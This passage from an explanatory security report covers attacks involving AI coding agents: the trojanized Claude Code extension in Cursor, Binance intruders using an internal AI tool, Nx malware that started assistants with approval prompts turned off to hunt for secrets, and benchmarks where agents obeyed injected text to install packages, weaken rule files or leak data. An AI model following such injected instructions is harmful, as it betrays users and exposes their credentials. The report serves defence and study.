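| Open request for personal details | 66.1% | 40.3% | 27.1% |
| Request worked into factual text | 88.6% | 86.7% | 81.2% |

These figures measure delivery of the text, not theft of data. The first theft can succeed even if the filters block every reply, because the data leaves in the outgoing request and both filters inspected only replies.

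Zhang and Pei also estimate how much a longer conversation would reveal, but this part is a calculation and not an experiment with users. They multiply the average trigger rate, 97%, by the delivery rate. With LLM Guard in place, that gives

0.97 × 0.812 ≈ 0.79

as the chance that a turn succeeds. If each success reveals two details, five turns would yield about 7.8 details from a profile of ten. This assumes that the user answers every question and never changes the subject. If there is only an even chance at each turn that the conversation continues as the attacker needs, they put the yield at 2.6. The formula printed beside that estimate gives roughly half as much, so it is best to treat these numbers as a rough indication that longer conversations leak more.

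The attack needs an agent that can both read private memory and contact an unfamiliar server. Zhang and Pei say this is common among people who run open models themselves, and less so in hosted services that allow only approved connections. They recommend limiting outgoing requests to approved hosts, flagging long unreadable strings in a call's arguments, and requiring special permission before the same task can read memory and send data to the network. They tested none of these measures, but the measures seem better suited to this attack than the filters, and would also catch some calls forged by a gateway, because they check what a call does regardless of who wrote it.

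### The altered Claude Code extension

Cursor is based on VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, and can use VS Code extensions. Cursor's marketplace gets these extensions from a public registry called Open VSX and keeps copies in a cache for faster downloads. On 29 October 2026, an attacker put altered copies of Anthropic's Claude Code extension directly into that cache.

Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*, from 13 November, explains how the attacker got there. Cursor had given an access key to Fireworks, a company it used for training and running models. Fireworks exposed the key, and the attacker used it to copy records of coding agents' sessions, mostly from 2025. Cursor had permission to train models on these records, but a few still contained users' and developers' credentials. Starting with those credentials, the attacker got into some of Cursor's internal tools and eventually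 found a credential that gave write access to the marketplace's cache.

Saved coding-agent sessions deserve the same protection as a password store. They can include anything from the files and command output the agent read, including keys the developer has long forgotten. Cursor says fewer than 0.05% of users who weren't in its Privacy Mode had session records exposed, and less than 0.01% of customers had API credentials exposed.

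The altered copies were available from about 2:27 a.m. to 1:35 p.m. Pacific time. Cursor's *Security notice* first named only version 2.1.313, but the company later added 2.1.312. Cursor estimates that at most 5,000 users were affected, based on who requested the cached versions that day, so the number of machines that ran the code may be lower. Jenn Gile of OpenSourceMalware, a group that catalogues malicious packages, warned in The Hacker News' *Official Claude Code Extension on Cursor Marketplace Trojanized with Persistent SSH Backdoor* (2026) that automatic updates could have delivered the malware, so some users may not have chosen to install it.

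Early reports disagreed about which marketplace had carried the malicious extension. OpenSourceMalware's *Trojanized Claude Code Extension Plants an SSH Backdoor* (2026) said that attackers had compromised Anthropic's official extension on Open VSX and might have taken over an Anthropic employee's account. Socket's *Cursor Removes Malicious Claude Code 2.1.313 Extension From Its Marketplace* (2026), published the same morning, reported that the malicious version was in Cursor's marketplace. Cursor's investigation later found that Open VSX had never carried it.

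### What it installed, and why login would often fail

OpenSourceMalware found that the fake extension differed from the real one in only one file, which began with 66 added lines of code. Those lines ran before Anthropic's own code, and the extension then worked as usual. The added code was never part of Claude's input. It was ordinary malware that ran with the user's permissions because the user trusted the extension.

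The code tried to give the attacker lasting remote access through SSH. It added the attacker's key to the list of keys the machine accepts, with a label that made the key look like part of a monitoring service. It then tried to turn on the machine's SSH service and open a reverse tunnel, in which the victim's machine connects to the attacker's server and the attacker uses that connection to get back in. This can bypass a firewall that blocks only incoming connections. Background scripts retried the tunnel about once a minute.

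The attacker couldn't log in through the tunnel, though, unless an SSH service was running on the victim's machine. Turning the service on requires administrator rights, which the extension didn't have on most Windows and macOS machines. Cursor also found errors in the malicious code and says this step would have failed except in very unusual circumstances. A developer whose SSH service was already running was probably in more danger, because the extension added the attacker's key anyway.

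Even when login failed, the code sent the attacker a description of the machine. According to The Hacker News, this included the user's name, public IP address and Git email, and the names of up to 40 environment variables that seemed to hold secrets. The code didn't send the variables' values, but the attacker could still use the names to work out which cloud services a developer used, and therefore which machines were worth more effort.

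Cursor removed the altered copies, shut down the whole extension marketplace and rebuilt it. It found no tampering with other extensions, and the hosting company helped it take the attacker's server offline. It also published scripts for cleaning infected machines, because uninstalling the extension leaves the background scripts in place. Users still had to replace any credentials accessible from an affected machine. Cursor stopped using Fireworks to run its models and replaced all the credentials used in its internal systems. It last saw the attacker on 1 November and blocked that attempt.

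Anthropic published a clean version, 2.1.314, on Open VSX and Microsoft's marketplace. *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* reports a post by a member of Anthropic's technical staff saying that the copies on the company's official channels were fine. Cursor agrees that the attack didn't exploit a vulnerability in Anthropic's product. The tampering took place after Anthropic had released the extension, which limits what the company could have done about it.

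### Amazon Q, Nx Console and Miasma

In July 2025 someone got hostile instructions into a release of Amazon Q's extension for VS Code, directing Amazon's own coding agent to delete the user's files and cloud resources. Amazon said that a syntax error kept the code from running. The attack also depended on the model carrying out plainly destructive orders. The altered Claude Code extension avoided this weakness, because code inside an extension can delete files without using a model.

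Nx Console, another editor extension, was involved in the theft of GitHub's internal repositories in May 2026. An extension normally has the same access as the developer who runs it, so attackers can steal a company's source code through a tool that one employee installed, even if the company's servers have no flaws.

The Miasma worm used the start-up settings of coding assistants. As with the settings Codex changed in the Downloads case, a command placed there can run at every start, even after someone removes the original malware. Developers also share project settings along with the code, which could help the worm spread to other machines and projects.

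### Pins, signatures and delays

Pinning protected LiteLLM's Docker image because the pinned versions were published before the attack. It would have been less protection for users of the Claude Code extension. The attacker altered cached copies under Anthropic's version numbers, so an editor set to install exactly version 2.1.313 could have received the malicious file.

A pin therefore needs a fingerprint of the genuine file, as lock files usually have, and the installer has to compare the download with it. Plugin4Shell, from September 2026, shows that recording an exact version or fingerprint protects nobody if the software doesn't check what it receives. The fingerprint also has to come from somewhere the attacker can't edit, because a copy stored next to the extension in Cursor's cache would have been as easy to replace as the extension.

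Signatures help with this problem because the publisher can sign many releases with one key, and users only need to know the matching public key. LiteLLM has signed its Docker images since version 1.83.0. It recommends fetching the public key by commit hash, a fingerprint of a particular state of the source code that nobody can redirect to different contents. Its instructions also include a more convenient method that uses a release tag, a readable name that is reliable only while the repository's rules stop people from moving it.

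If Cursor's editor had required a valid signature from Anthropic, the altered extension would have failed the check unless the attacker also had Anthropic's signing key. Signatures are less helpful when the attacker has broken into the build pipeline. In LiteLLM's case, a signing key stored with the publishing credentials might have been stolen too. The key should be kept in a separate system, preferably one that requires a person's approval before signing a release.

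Waiting a day before installing new versions would have been enough to avoid the malicious LiteLLM packages, which were available for less than an hour. Whether a delay would have blocked the altered extension depends on how the software measures a version's age. If it counts from the day Anthropic released that version number, an old version with new, malicious contents could pass. A delay also postpones security fixes, which matters for a gateway with flaws like those Obsidian Security found. An operator could reasonably make an exception for urgent fixes, provided somebody confirms with the publisher that the release is genuine.

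None of these measures would expose a Back-Reveal model. Its fingerprint would match, its signature could be valid, and waiting would help only if someone discovered the backdoor in the meantime. Fingerprints and signatures confirm that a file is the one its publisher released, so they offer little protection when the publisher is the attacker.

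## The Binance theft: intruders who used the company's own AI tool

A company's AI tools can also help an attacker who has already broken in. Intruders often start on one employee's computer and have to move to something more valuable, a step called lateral movement. On 29 October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion in digital assets from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, after using one of its internal AI tools to get from one engineer's computer to two others.

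Binance (2026) published an initial report on 3 November, saying that its investigation was continuing and that it would keep some technical details confidential. Constantin (2026) reports in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* that the FBI blames North Korea, which denies responsibility.

### A fake installer and a fake employer

In June an engineer on the team that runs Binance's wallet systems, whom Binance calls Engineer A, wanted to install an AI coding tool. To do so, the engineer first searched the web for Homebrew, a program that installs other software on Macs. Muncaster (2026) reports in *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* that a malicious search advert led the engineer to a tampered copy. Binance detected the problem, replaced the computer and changed the related credentials, but the attackers had already learned what Engineer A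 did and who else worked on the wallets.

Max Howell, who created Homebrew, blamed Google for the theft because Google had shown obvious malware in its search results. AAPL Ch.'s *Binance、約1兆円相当の暗号資産が流出した問題に関し、検索エンジンに表示されたWebサイトから改ざんされたHomebrewをインストールした事が始まりだったと発表。* (2026) quotes the comment and notes that fake Homebrew sites had appeared at the top of Google's results before. Google could have prevented the June infection, but the infection gave the attackers only information, and they still had to find another way in.

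They found it in September through Engineer B, who was looking for a new job and whose profile on a recruitment platform mentioned Binance. Someone posing as a project director contacted the engineer there. A supposed HR representative then held a live video interview and shared a social media account with personal photos and videos. In a second interview, someone posing as the chief executive of a company that didn't exist told Engineer B to download a coding assignment onto a work computer. The assignment contained malware that ran during setup, much like the fake coding exercise that Google Cloud described. The malware replaced part of a legitimate development tool and contacted the attackers' server, and Binance's security software didn't detect it.

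### What the AI tool did on 20 October

On 20 October the attackers used Engineer B's computer to reach the internal AI tool. Muncaster writes that they used the tool to compromise the machines of Engineer A and of Engineer C, who developed wallet software. On Engineer A's machine they found a token that let its holder deploy containers (packaged programs) on Binance's servers.

None of the published accounts explains what the AI tool was, which systems it could reach or how it gave the attackers access to a colleague's computer. Binance lists "compromised internal AI tooling" among the methods used, which could mean that the attackers broke into the tool itself or that they simply used it as Engineer B. It's also unclear whether a language model made any of the decisions. Other cases suggest several possible explanations, each of which would call for a different defence:

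| What the tool may have allowed | What would have limited it |
|---|---|
| An agent could run commands on several employees' machines | Letting each employee's session act only on that employee's machine |
| The tool stored other employees' sessions or credentials, like the records stolen from Cursor | Separating each user's records and removing secrets before saving them |
| Employees shared settings or extensions that ran on every user's machine | Requiring a second person to approve changes to shared files |
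| An assistant read text that the attackers had planted for a colleague | Restricting what an agent can do after reading a colleague's text |
| The tool only answered questions about Binance's staff and systems, and the attackers then used ordinary hacking | Limiting answers to what the employee's job requires |

Binance later rebuilt the tool and its access controls, which makes excessive permissions a plausible cause. The rebuild doesn't confirm this, because a company would probably rebuild any system that intruders had used.

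Binance says it replaced Engineer A's computer and changed all the related credentials in June, so it is also unclear why the attackers found a useful token on that engineer's machine in October. Binance may have issued a new token for ordinary work, which would point to the risk of keeping such credentials on laptops, or the June clean-up may have missed an old one.

### From a deployment token to the wallets

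An exchange keeps some of its customers' money in hot wallets, which are connected to the internet so that the exchange can pay withdrawals quickly. At Binance, an internal signing service approves payments from these wallets by adding a cryptographic signature, and the blockchain then carries them out.

On 29 October, between 17:15 and 19:56, the attackers logged on to Engineer C's computer, used the token from Engineer A to deploy a container and started a malicious script. The script bypassed the normal withdrawal process and sent payment requests directly to the signing service. From 20:05 to 20:09 UTC, five hot wallets sent 233.46 million XRP to the attackers, and other wallets sent Solana and Optimism tokens. Binance then received an internal alert, but 18,270 bitcoin left afterwards.

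In its *Security Incident Update* of 30 October, Binance said it had found no evidence that a private key had leaked. Donnelly (2026), in *How the Biggest Theft in History Happened*, explains that the attackers didn't need a key because Binance's own systems signed every transaction the attackers wrote. The signing service was a confused deputy, much like Hardy's compiler, and would have been one even if Binance had used no language model.

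Suspending withdrawals didn't stop the theft. The attackers had also used the signing service to give their own program partial control over an Ethereum wallet, through a mechanism called EIP-7702. This permission stayed valid on the blockchain whatever Binance did to its withdrawal system. Binance had to send new transactions to revoke it, and because the wallet had no single private key, staff first had to work out a special procedure. The last unauthorised transfer went through at 23:56 UTC, nearly four hours after the first. Binance revoked the permission 14 minutes later.

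About $2.85 billion of the stolen assets had been frozen or intercepted by 3 November. Binance said it would cover the whole loss itself.

### How much the AI tool mattered

Ori Segal, a security executive interviewed in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, argues that the only new element was the victim's own AI tool and that the other steps needed no AI.

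This is mostly right. Thieves were using fake recruiters, malicious downloads and stolen tokens long before companies had AI tools. The abuse of EIP-7702 was fairly new, since Ethereum introduced the mechanism only in 2025, but it has nothing to do with AI.

A victim's AI tool can give attackers access as well as the skill they could get from their own AI. Symantec's *How AI Revived a Stalled Attack on a U.S. Retailer* describes intruders in September 2026 whose hand-typed commands kept failing against security software. The next day they switched to long, error-free scripts that a model had apparently written, and within minutes they were collecting credentials and moving through the network. Symantec had investigated dozens of AI-assisted attacks since May. Binance's attackers could presumably have used their own model too, but it wouldn't have come with permissions inside Binance.

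They controlled Engineer B's computer and knew who worked on the wallets, so they could also have sent Engineer A a file from a real colleague's account, looked for saved passwords, or added malicious code to a project the engineers shared. They could have arranged another fake interview. Any of these might have worked, but each would have given Binance another chance to notice. Its security team had caught the June infection and says it stopped 57 suspected North Korean attacks in 2026.

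Donnelly reports that Bitget, another exchange, lost $387 million "the same way" in September. Donnelly was writing before Binance disclosed the AI tool, and the comparison seems to concern how the thieves moved the money out. It is therefore weak evidence about how they reached the wallets, including whether they needed a victim's AI tool.

The AI tool probably made the intrusion faster or harder to detect, and this attempt might have failed without it. It had much less effect on the size of the loss. A signing service that refused large payments to unfamiliar addresses, or held them for a person's approval, would have limited the theft however the attackers got in.

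The attackers used the deployment token nine days after stealing it. If it had expired after a day, it would have been useless by then, unless they still controlled Engineer A's machine and could take a fresh one. Binance could also have tied the token to that machine, so that it wouldn't work from Engineer C's. A useful log of the AI tool's activity would record which employee's session made each request, which machine the request affected and which credential it used. With such a log, Engineer B's session accessing two wallet engineers' computers should have stood out, unless the tool routinely did this.

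### Nx: malware that questioned the victim's assistant

The attackers in the Nx case used AI tools on each victim's machine. Nx is a popular set of JavaScript tools for managing large software projects. On 26 August 2025, the attackers published malicious versions of it on npm, using a publishing token they had stolen through a flaw in one of the project's GitHub workflows. This incident was separate from the Nx Console compromise of May 2026.

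An install script searched the developer's computer for credentials and cryptocurrency wallets. It also checked for the command-line assistants Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Amazon Q. If it found any, it started them with their approval prompts turned off and asked them in plain English to list files that might hold secrets. The malware then uploaded what it collected to a new public repository in the victim's GitHub account.

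The malware was already running as the user, so the assistants gave it no extra permissions. They did save the attackers from writing a search rule for every kind of secret, and a request in English is harder for a scanner to recognise than code that opens known password files. GitGuardian, a company that looks for leaked credentials, found that some assistants had refused the request. A model's training could therefore reduce the damage in this case, but only the part that depended on the model, because the script also had ways of stealing tokens without it.

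Developers almost never want a package installation to start an AI assistant with its safeguards off, so a process log showing this would have been a clear warning. Investigators could also find what the malware had asked for in the assistants' saved sessions, and the new public repository in GitHub's logs. Removing the repositories wasn't enough, because someone might already have copied them, and attackers later used stolen GitHub tokens to make victims' private repositories public. Victims had to revoke every token the script could have read, including those the assistants hadn't listed.

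### Salesloft Drift: a chatbot's tokens without the chatbot

Drift, made by Salesloft, is a chat assistant that businesses put on their websites to talk to potential customers. Many businesses had given Drift access tokens to connect it to Salesforce, where they kept customer records. Attackers got into Salesloft's GitHub account between March and June 2025, then into Drift's cloud systems, where they stole these tokens.

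From 8 to 18 August they used the tokens to copy data from customers' Salesforce accounts. Google's threat researchers estimated that the theft affected more than 700 organisations. Salesforce accepted the requests because they carried valid tokens. The attackers didn't talk to the chatbot or deceive a model. They also searched the stolen records for passwords and cloud keys that people had pasted into support cases, which could give them access to more systems. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, found 104 of its API tokens in its stolen data.

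The useful logs were in Salesforce, where an integration that normally adds sales contacts was suddenly exporting large numbers of records, often from unfamiliar network addresses. The attackers deleted some of the export jobs, but Google reported that the underlying event logs survived. Okta, which makes sign-in software, blocked an attempt to use its stolen token because it had restricted its integration to approved addresses.

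Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's tokens on 20 August, which closed this route for every customer. Revoking the tokens didn't cancel the passwords and keys in the stolen records. Each business had to find those in its own support cases and replace them, much as Cursor's users had to consider everything their saved coding sessions might contain.

### SesameOp: commands hidden in AI traffic

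In July 2025 Microsoft's incident responders investigated an organisation where intruders had been in the network for months. They found malware that they named SesameOp and described publicly that November. SesameOp communicated with its operators through OpenAI's Assistants API, a service for building AI assistants, rather than through a command-and-control server, whose unfamiliar address a defender might spot. The operators left encrypted commands on OpenAI's service. The malware collected them, ran them on the victim's machine and left the results in the same place.

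The attackers used OpenAI's service to store commands and didn't exploit a flaw in its software. No model had to read or write the commands, so a safer model would have made no difference. The victim's firewall handled the traffic as an encrypted connection to a reputable company. The same weakness let agents leak data through GitHub and Hugging Face.

A company can't block every connection to OpenAI if its employees use the service, but it can log which machine and program make each one. A server with no AI software on it has little reason to contact OpenAI. A company that sends all its model traffic through a gateway can also block every direct connection, so that malware using an outsider's API key stands out. Revoking the key was harder in this case than in the others, because it belonged to the attackers' account and the victim couldn't cancel it. OpenAI disabled the key and the account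 after Microsoft shared its findings. The intruders could have opened another account or switched to another service, so the victim still had to find and remove the malware.

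## How often injected instructions succeed, and what training and filters change

Unlike SesameOp, many of the earlier attacks worked only because a model followed a stranger's text. Researchers measure how often this happens with an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the model or system did what the attacker wanted. Published rates for coding agents range from 0% to nearly 97%. Much of that spread arises because the tests differ in the model, the product around it, how many tries the attacker gets, whether the attacker adapts to the defence, and what counts as a success.

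### AIShellJack, an early baseline

In *Your AI, My Shell*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) built a testing tool called AIShellJack and used it on mid-2025 releases of Cursor and GitHub Copilot. They put hostile text into rule files, which developers often copy from the internet to teach an agent their coding conventions. Each of the 314 texts contained an instruction to do something an intruder might do, from listing the machine's settings to creating a user account. The researchers then asked the agent to tidy up a project according to the rules and recorded every command it ran.

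When Cursor chose the model automatically, the attacks succeeded between 66.9% and 84.1% of the time, depending on the project. On one of the five projects, Liu and colleagues also tried two particular models in both editors:

| Model | In Cursor | In GitHub Copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 69.1% | 52.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 41.1% |

Gemini was the more vulnerable of the two models in Cursor but the less vulnerable in Copilot. An attack's success rate therefore depends on both the model and the product, and it may not hold when a company uses the same model in another product.

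The researchers counted an attack as successful if the agent ran a command that matched part of the intended one, even if the attack never finished. In a sample they checked by hand, 89.6% of the successes had run to completion. They also counted a harmless-looking command, such as one that lists settings, the same as one that creates an account. With Cursor's automatic choice of model, attacks that only gathered information about the machine succeeded 91.1% of the time, compared with 55.6% for attacks that sent data out.

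The test made attacks easier by letting both editors run any command without asking, but harder by using plain hostile texts with little disguise. When the researchers reworded a smaller set of 20 attacks without changing the requested actions, the number that succeeded ranged from 0 to 19, depending on the wording. A low success rate can therefore reflect either a robust agent or poorly written attacks.

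### IssueTrojanBench and newer agents

In July 2026, *IssueTrojanBench* (Singh, Yang and Chen, 2026) tested Cursor, Claude Code and Codex Desktop with the more recent models GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The attacker's text was in an issue that the user wanted the agent to resolve, or in an attachment, such as a PDF. Of these attacks, 66.5% got past every safeguard in the model and the product.

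Vaughan's summary of *IssueTrojanBench* explains that the researchers started with six issues from two real projects, turned them into 696 hostile variants and ran each variant on six combinations of agent and model. The results depended heavily on what the attacker wanted:

| What the text told the agent to do | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Install a package of the attacker's choice | 96.6% |
| Weaken the rules in an instruction file | 84.7% |
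| Leave a script that would run again later | 59.8% |
| Overload the machine | 24.9% |

The headline figure of 66.5% is the average of these four. Testing only package installation would have given nearly 97% for the same agents, and testing only overload attacks would have given about 25%. The models seem to have refused requests that looked harmful. Installing a package rarely looks harmful, because fixing a bug often requires it, and the person who attacked Cline also relied on this.

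The experiment tested 696 variants in each of six combinations, for a total of 4,176 runs, but many of the runs were close to repeats of one another. Moving the injected text, translating it into French or changing its capital letters made no difference to the outcome, and five of the six ways of delivering it had exactly the same success rate, 72.2%. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence about the range of attacks an agent would meet in practice than the number of runs suggests.

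Attacks succeeded 84.8% of the time with GPT-5.3 Codex and 41.1% with Sonnet 4.6. Singh and colleagues found that the rejections came almost entirely from the models. By Vaughan's account, the model openly refused in 82.9% of the 1,400 blocked runs and treated the source of the text as untrusted in the rest, so the agents' own software blocked nothing. Spotlighting, the defence Microsoft used in Azure DevOps, didn't prevent the attacks in any combination where the researchers tried it.

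This seems to conflict with AIShellJack, where Claude did better in Copilot than in Cursor, and with the tests by Xie and colleagues, where redesigned software stopped attacks through tool descriptions. The most likely explanation is that a product's protections work only against particular routes of attack. For example, hiding a malicious tool's description from the model does not help when the user has told the agent to read the hostile text.

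### What the companies report

AI companies publish their own results in system cards, documents that describe how they tested a new model. The most detailed figures on repeated attempts come from Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. According to VentureBeat, the card separates results by type of task, number of attempts and use of safeguards. Digital Applied (2026) takes a figure for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from the June card. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives OpenAI's August figures for GPT-5.6 Sol, and *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) gives the October figures for its successor. The rows below come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the companies or their models.

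| Model | Test | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding, 200 attempts, safeguards off | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Controlling a screen, one attempt, safeguards off | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Controlling a screen, 200 attempts, safeguards off | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Controlling a screen, 200 attempts, safeguards on | 57.1% |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Coding, adaptive attacks, 200 attempts per scenario | 0.41% |
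| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's indirect injection tests, average | 3.77% |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI's indirect injection tests | 2.87% |

Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in the coding setting, but most attacks succeeded in another. A company that relied only on the coding result would have badly misjudged the risk of letting the model operate a web browser.

Even one company's results are hard to compare over time. In the June card, Opus 4.8 scored 2.09% on the coding test, while the older Opus 4.6 scored 0% in February. The newer model isn't necessarily weaker, because Anthropic may have tested it against stronger attacks. The fall from 2.09% to 0.41% is better evidence because both numbers come from the same test. Even so, Anthropic calls Mythos 5 broadly comparable to Opus 4.8 and the earlier Mythos Preview on this kind of attack, with scores between the two on coding and computer use. Mythos 5 did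 get the best result so far on an outside benchmark run by the security company Gray Swan.

The success rate OpenAI reported for indirect injections also fell between August and October, but that shows progress only if OpenAI used the same attacks both times. TechRepublic adds that the percentages describe attempts in OpenAI's test environments, not the probability of a real breach. Google disclosed less than OpenAI, since its model card for Gemini 3 gave no absolute success rates, according to VentureBeat.

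All these models have successors. Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reviewed Anthropic's newest card on 11 November, and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) came out on 17 November.

### What 200 attempts do to a small rate

A success rate of 1% sounds safe, but an attacker can usually try again. If the chance of success is 1% per attempt and the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't affect the chances of the next, then each fails with probability 0.99 and all 200 fail with probability 0.99^200. The chance that at least one succeeds is

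1 − 0.99^200 ≈ 0.87

or about 87%. Cutting the rate per attempt to 0.1% would lower this to about 18%, so better training can matter a lot even if it never reaches zero.

Real attempts aren't independent, so the formula can be far off. At a 17.8% chance per attempt, independent attempts against Opus 4.6 would have reached a 79% success rate after eight tries, but it actually took 200. This is probably because some scenarios are much harder to attack than others, and a text that has failed once tends to fail again for the same reason. Many coding assistants also run with low randomness, which makes repeats even less useful.

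Suppose an attack always works in one scenario out of 100 and never works in the other 99, so its average success rate is 1%. An attacker who makes 200 attempts in every scenario still succeeds in only 1% of scenarios, rather than the 87% given by the formula for independent attempts. Readers of a system card therefore need to know whether a rate is per attempt or per scenario. By the same formula, a rate of 0.41% per attempt would mean a 56% chance of at least one success in 200 tries, but if 0.41% were the share of scenarios broken within 200 tries, it would already include the repetition.

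Dependence between attempts can also help the attacker, who may learn from each failure, as TrendAI did while refining its hostile ticket. David C advises logging failed tool and API calls because an attacker will probably have to refine the attack, and the failures may reveal it early.

Some attackers don't care which victim they get. If such an attacker sends the same email to 10,000 companies' assistants and the success rate is 1%, an average of 100 assistants will comply. The average is the same even if the outcomes are correlated, but the actual number could be far from 100 if most of the companies use the same model.

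### How training teaches a model to resist

In adversarial training, developers attack the model while training it. They give it tasks with hostile instructions mixed in and reward it for finishing the user's task without following those instructions. They turn attacks that still succeed into new training examples. OpenAI gets many of its attacks from GPT-Red, a model it trained through self-play, in which an attacker and a defender improve by competing with each other.

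Training makes the model better at resisting attacks like those it has practised on, and the developers hope the improvement carries over to other attacks. OpenAI also used GPT-Red to test GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed on about 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks. The result is impressive, but it covers only one very persistent attacker, and someone with a different approach might succeed more often.

Companies also train models to rank instructions by source. The developer's instructions outrank the user's, which outrank anything in a tool's result. Training uses conversations where these instructions conflict and rewards the model for following the higher-ranked one.

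Cross reports that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct attacks but 97.13% of indirect ones. Indirect attacks succeeded nearly 300 times as often, though the two tests may have differed in difficulty.

Ranking instructions helps when two of them conflict, but in an indirect attack they often don't. For example, a user asks an agent to fix a bug, and the issue says the fix requires a certain package. Neither the user nor the developer has forbidden installing it. An agent that ignored every instruction in a document couldn't follow a project's setup guide. This may be why package installation succeeded so often in IssueTrojanBench. The model can also rank an instruction incorrectly, as Ye and colleagues found when a text's style outweighed its label.

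An agent that refused to work on any issue would resist every injected instruction but fix no bugs. UK Government BEIS's *CodeIPI*, a benchmark for coding agents, therefore scores separately whether the agent resisted the injected instruction, whether it fixed the bug and whether it detected the attack.

### Detectors and false alarms

A detector is a separate program, often a small model trained on examples of attacks, that checks text before the main model reads it or checks an action before it runs. It typically gives each item a score, and the operator chooses the score at which to block. Lowering that threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless text and actions.

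The separation is useful because a detector can judge a command without reading the cover story that persuaded the main model. But the detector must be able to block the command, not just warn the main model as Claude Code's guard did in the tests by Xie and colleagues. In the screen-control test of Opus 4.6, turning on the safeguards lowered the attack success rate at 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%, a reduction of a little over a quarter.

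On GitHub, a detector would have to find a few attacks among many legitimate messages to AI tools. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* classified 1,936 pieces of hidden text addressed to AI systems and found 43 attacks. Another 374 were attempts to shape an AI's work in other ways, often by setting the language or format of its reviews. The remaining 1,519 were messages from a project to its own agents, or between those agents. A detector that flagged all this hidden text would be correct about once in every 45 flags.

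Wording alone won't reliably separate legitimate instructions from injected ones. One project's automated workflow posts a command, in capital letters, that its AI reviewer must carry out. Another project, LLaVA-OneVision-1.5, includes instructions for any coding agent to download the data, start a container and train a model, all without asking the user for confirmation. An attacker could write much the same thing. A detector would do better if it were also given the text's author and the user's request, but a filter given only the text lacks this information.

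David C is particularly wary of filters that block known bad phrases, since there are endless ways to rephrase an attack. Lists of forbidden commands have a similar weakness. When Liu and colleagues asked Cursor to write the unwanted action into the project's code instead of running it directly, it produced potentially malicious code in 277 of 314 tests. A filter on direct commands would not have inspected that code, though they didn't measure how often it achieved its purpose.

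### When the attacker knows the defence

Most tests of a new defence use attacks that already exist. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) found that stronger adaptive attacks, which change in response to the defence, get past published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (prompts that make a model break its safety rules). A near-zero attack success rate in the paper that introduces a defence may therefore only mean that nobody has seriously tried to beat it yet.

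EchoLeak exposed the same weakness in a commercial product's filters. AIShellJack and IssueTrojanBench both used fixed sets of attacks, which is one reason their success rates may be too low. Anthropic's coding test in June was more demanding because its attacks adapted, but a person with more time or a better idea could still succeed where the tester failed.

### Can anyone eliminate injection?

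Britain's National Cyber Security Centre says prompt injection can be reduced but not eliminated. David C, writing for the centre, argues that detectors, instruction priority and data markers all try to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that doesn't have one. David C tells buyers to beware of any product that claims to stop prompt injection, and to look for suppliers who can explain how their products reduce it.

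Injection success rates have been falling, which is a reason for more optimism. The clearest evidence comes from tests where only the model changed. In Anthropic's coding tests, the rate fell to a fifth of what it had been for Opus 4.8, and the tests by Xie and colleagues on Cline also showed a large improvement from one Claude Sonnet model to the next. If this continues, successful injections could become so rare that most companies stop worrying about them. Companies already accept security measures that occasionally fail, such as passwords, which a thief can guess.

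A measured injection success rate depends on which attacks were tried and when, and it may jump when somebody finds a new kind of wording. The odds of guessing a random password are more stable, because anyone can calculate them from its length and they are the same for every guesser. The standard fix for SQL injection works whatever the attacker types, a guarantee that testing on examples can't provide.

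The falling rates are consistent with the centre's position, which already allows for reduction, but they make that reduction more valuable than a phrase like "can only be reduced" suggests. An attacker who needs thousands of attempts instead of ten has to spend more and gives the defender many more chances to notice. Whether that is enough depends on how much harm a single success would do. A wrong label on a bug report is easy to correct, but an unauthorised release may reach every user within hours. David C suggests that if a system's security can't tolerate the remaining risk, it may not be a good use for a language model.

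## CaMeL and other designs that limit a deceived model

Training and filters can't rule out a successful injection, so a designer can assume that the model will sometimes follow hostile text, and restrict what the model can do when that happens. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) compares this approach to that of an operating system, which treats the programs it runs as untrusted and enforces its rules from outside them. An injection may still succeed, but the model can only do the harm that the rules allow.

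The best-known design of this kind is CaMeL (short for "capabilities for machine learning"), which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2025 in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. In CaMeL, capabilities are tags attached to pieces of data, whereas in Hardy's remedy for the compiler they were keys to files.

### Sending Bob a document

Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains the design with an example from the paper. A user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested in their last meeting, and says that the meeting notes contain Bob's email address and the name of the document. An ordinary agent would read the notes and then decide what to do next, so anyone who could edit the notes could influence that decision. CaMeL fixes the steps before anything reads the notes:

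1. A planning model receives the user's request and the descriptions of the tools, but not the notes. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python that finds the notes, extracts the document's name and Bob's address, fetches the document and emails it.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program. It stores the notes in a variable whose contents the planning model never sees.
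3. A second model, which has no tools, reads the notes and returns the values the program asked for, in a fixed format such as an email address.
4. The interpreter tags each value with its origin and with who may read it. A value computed from another inherits its tags, so Bob's address carries a tag showing that it came from the notes.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a small function written in advance that checks the tags on the arguments and allows or refuses the call.

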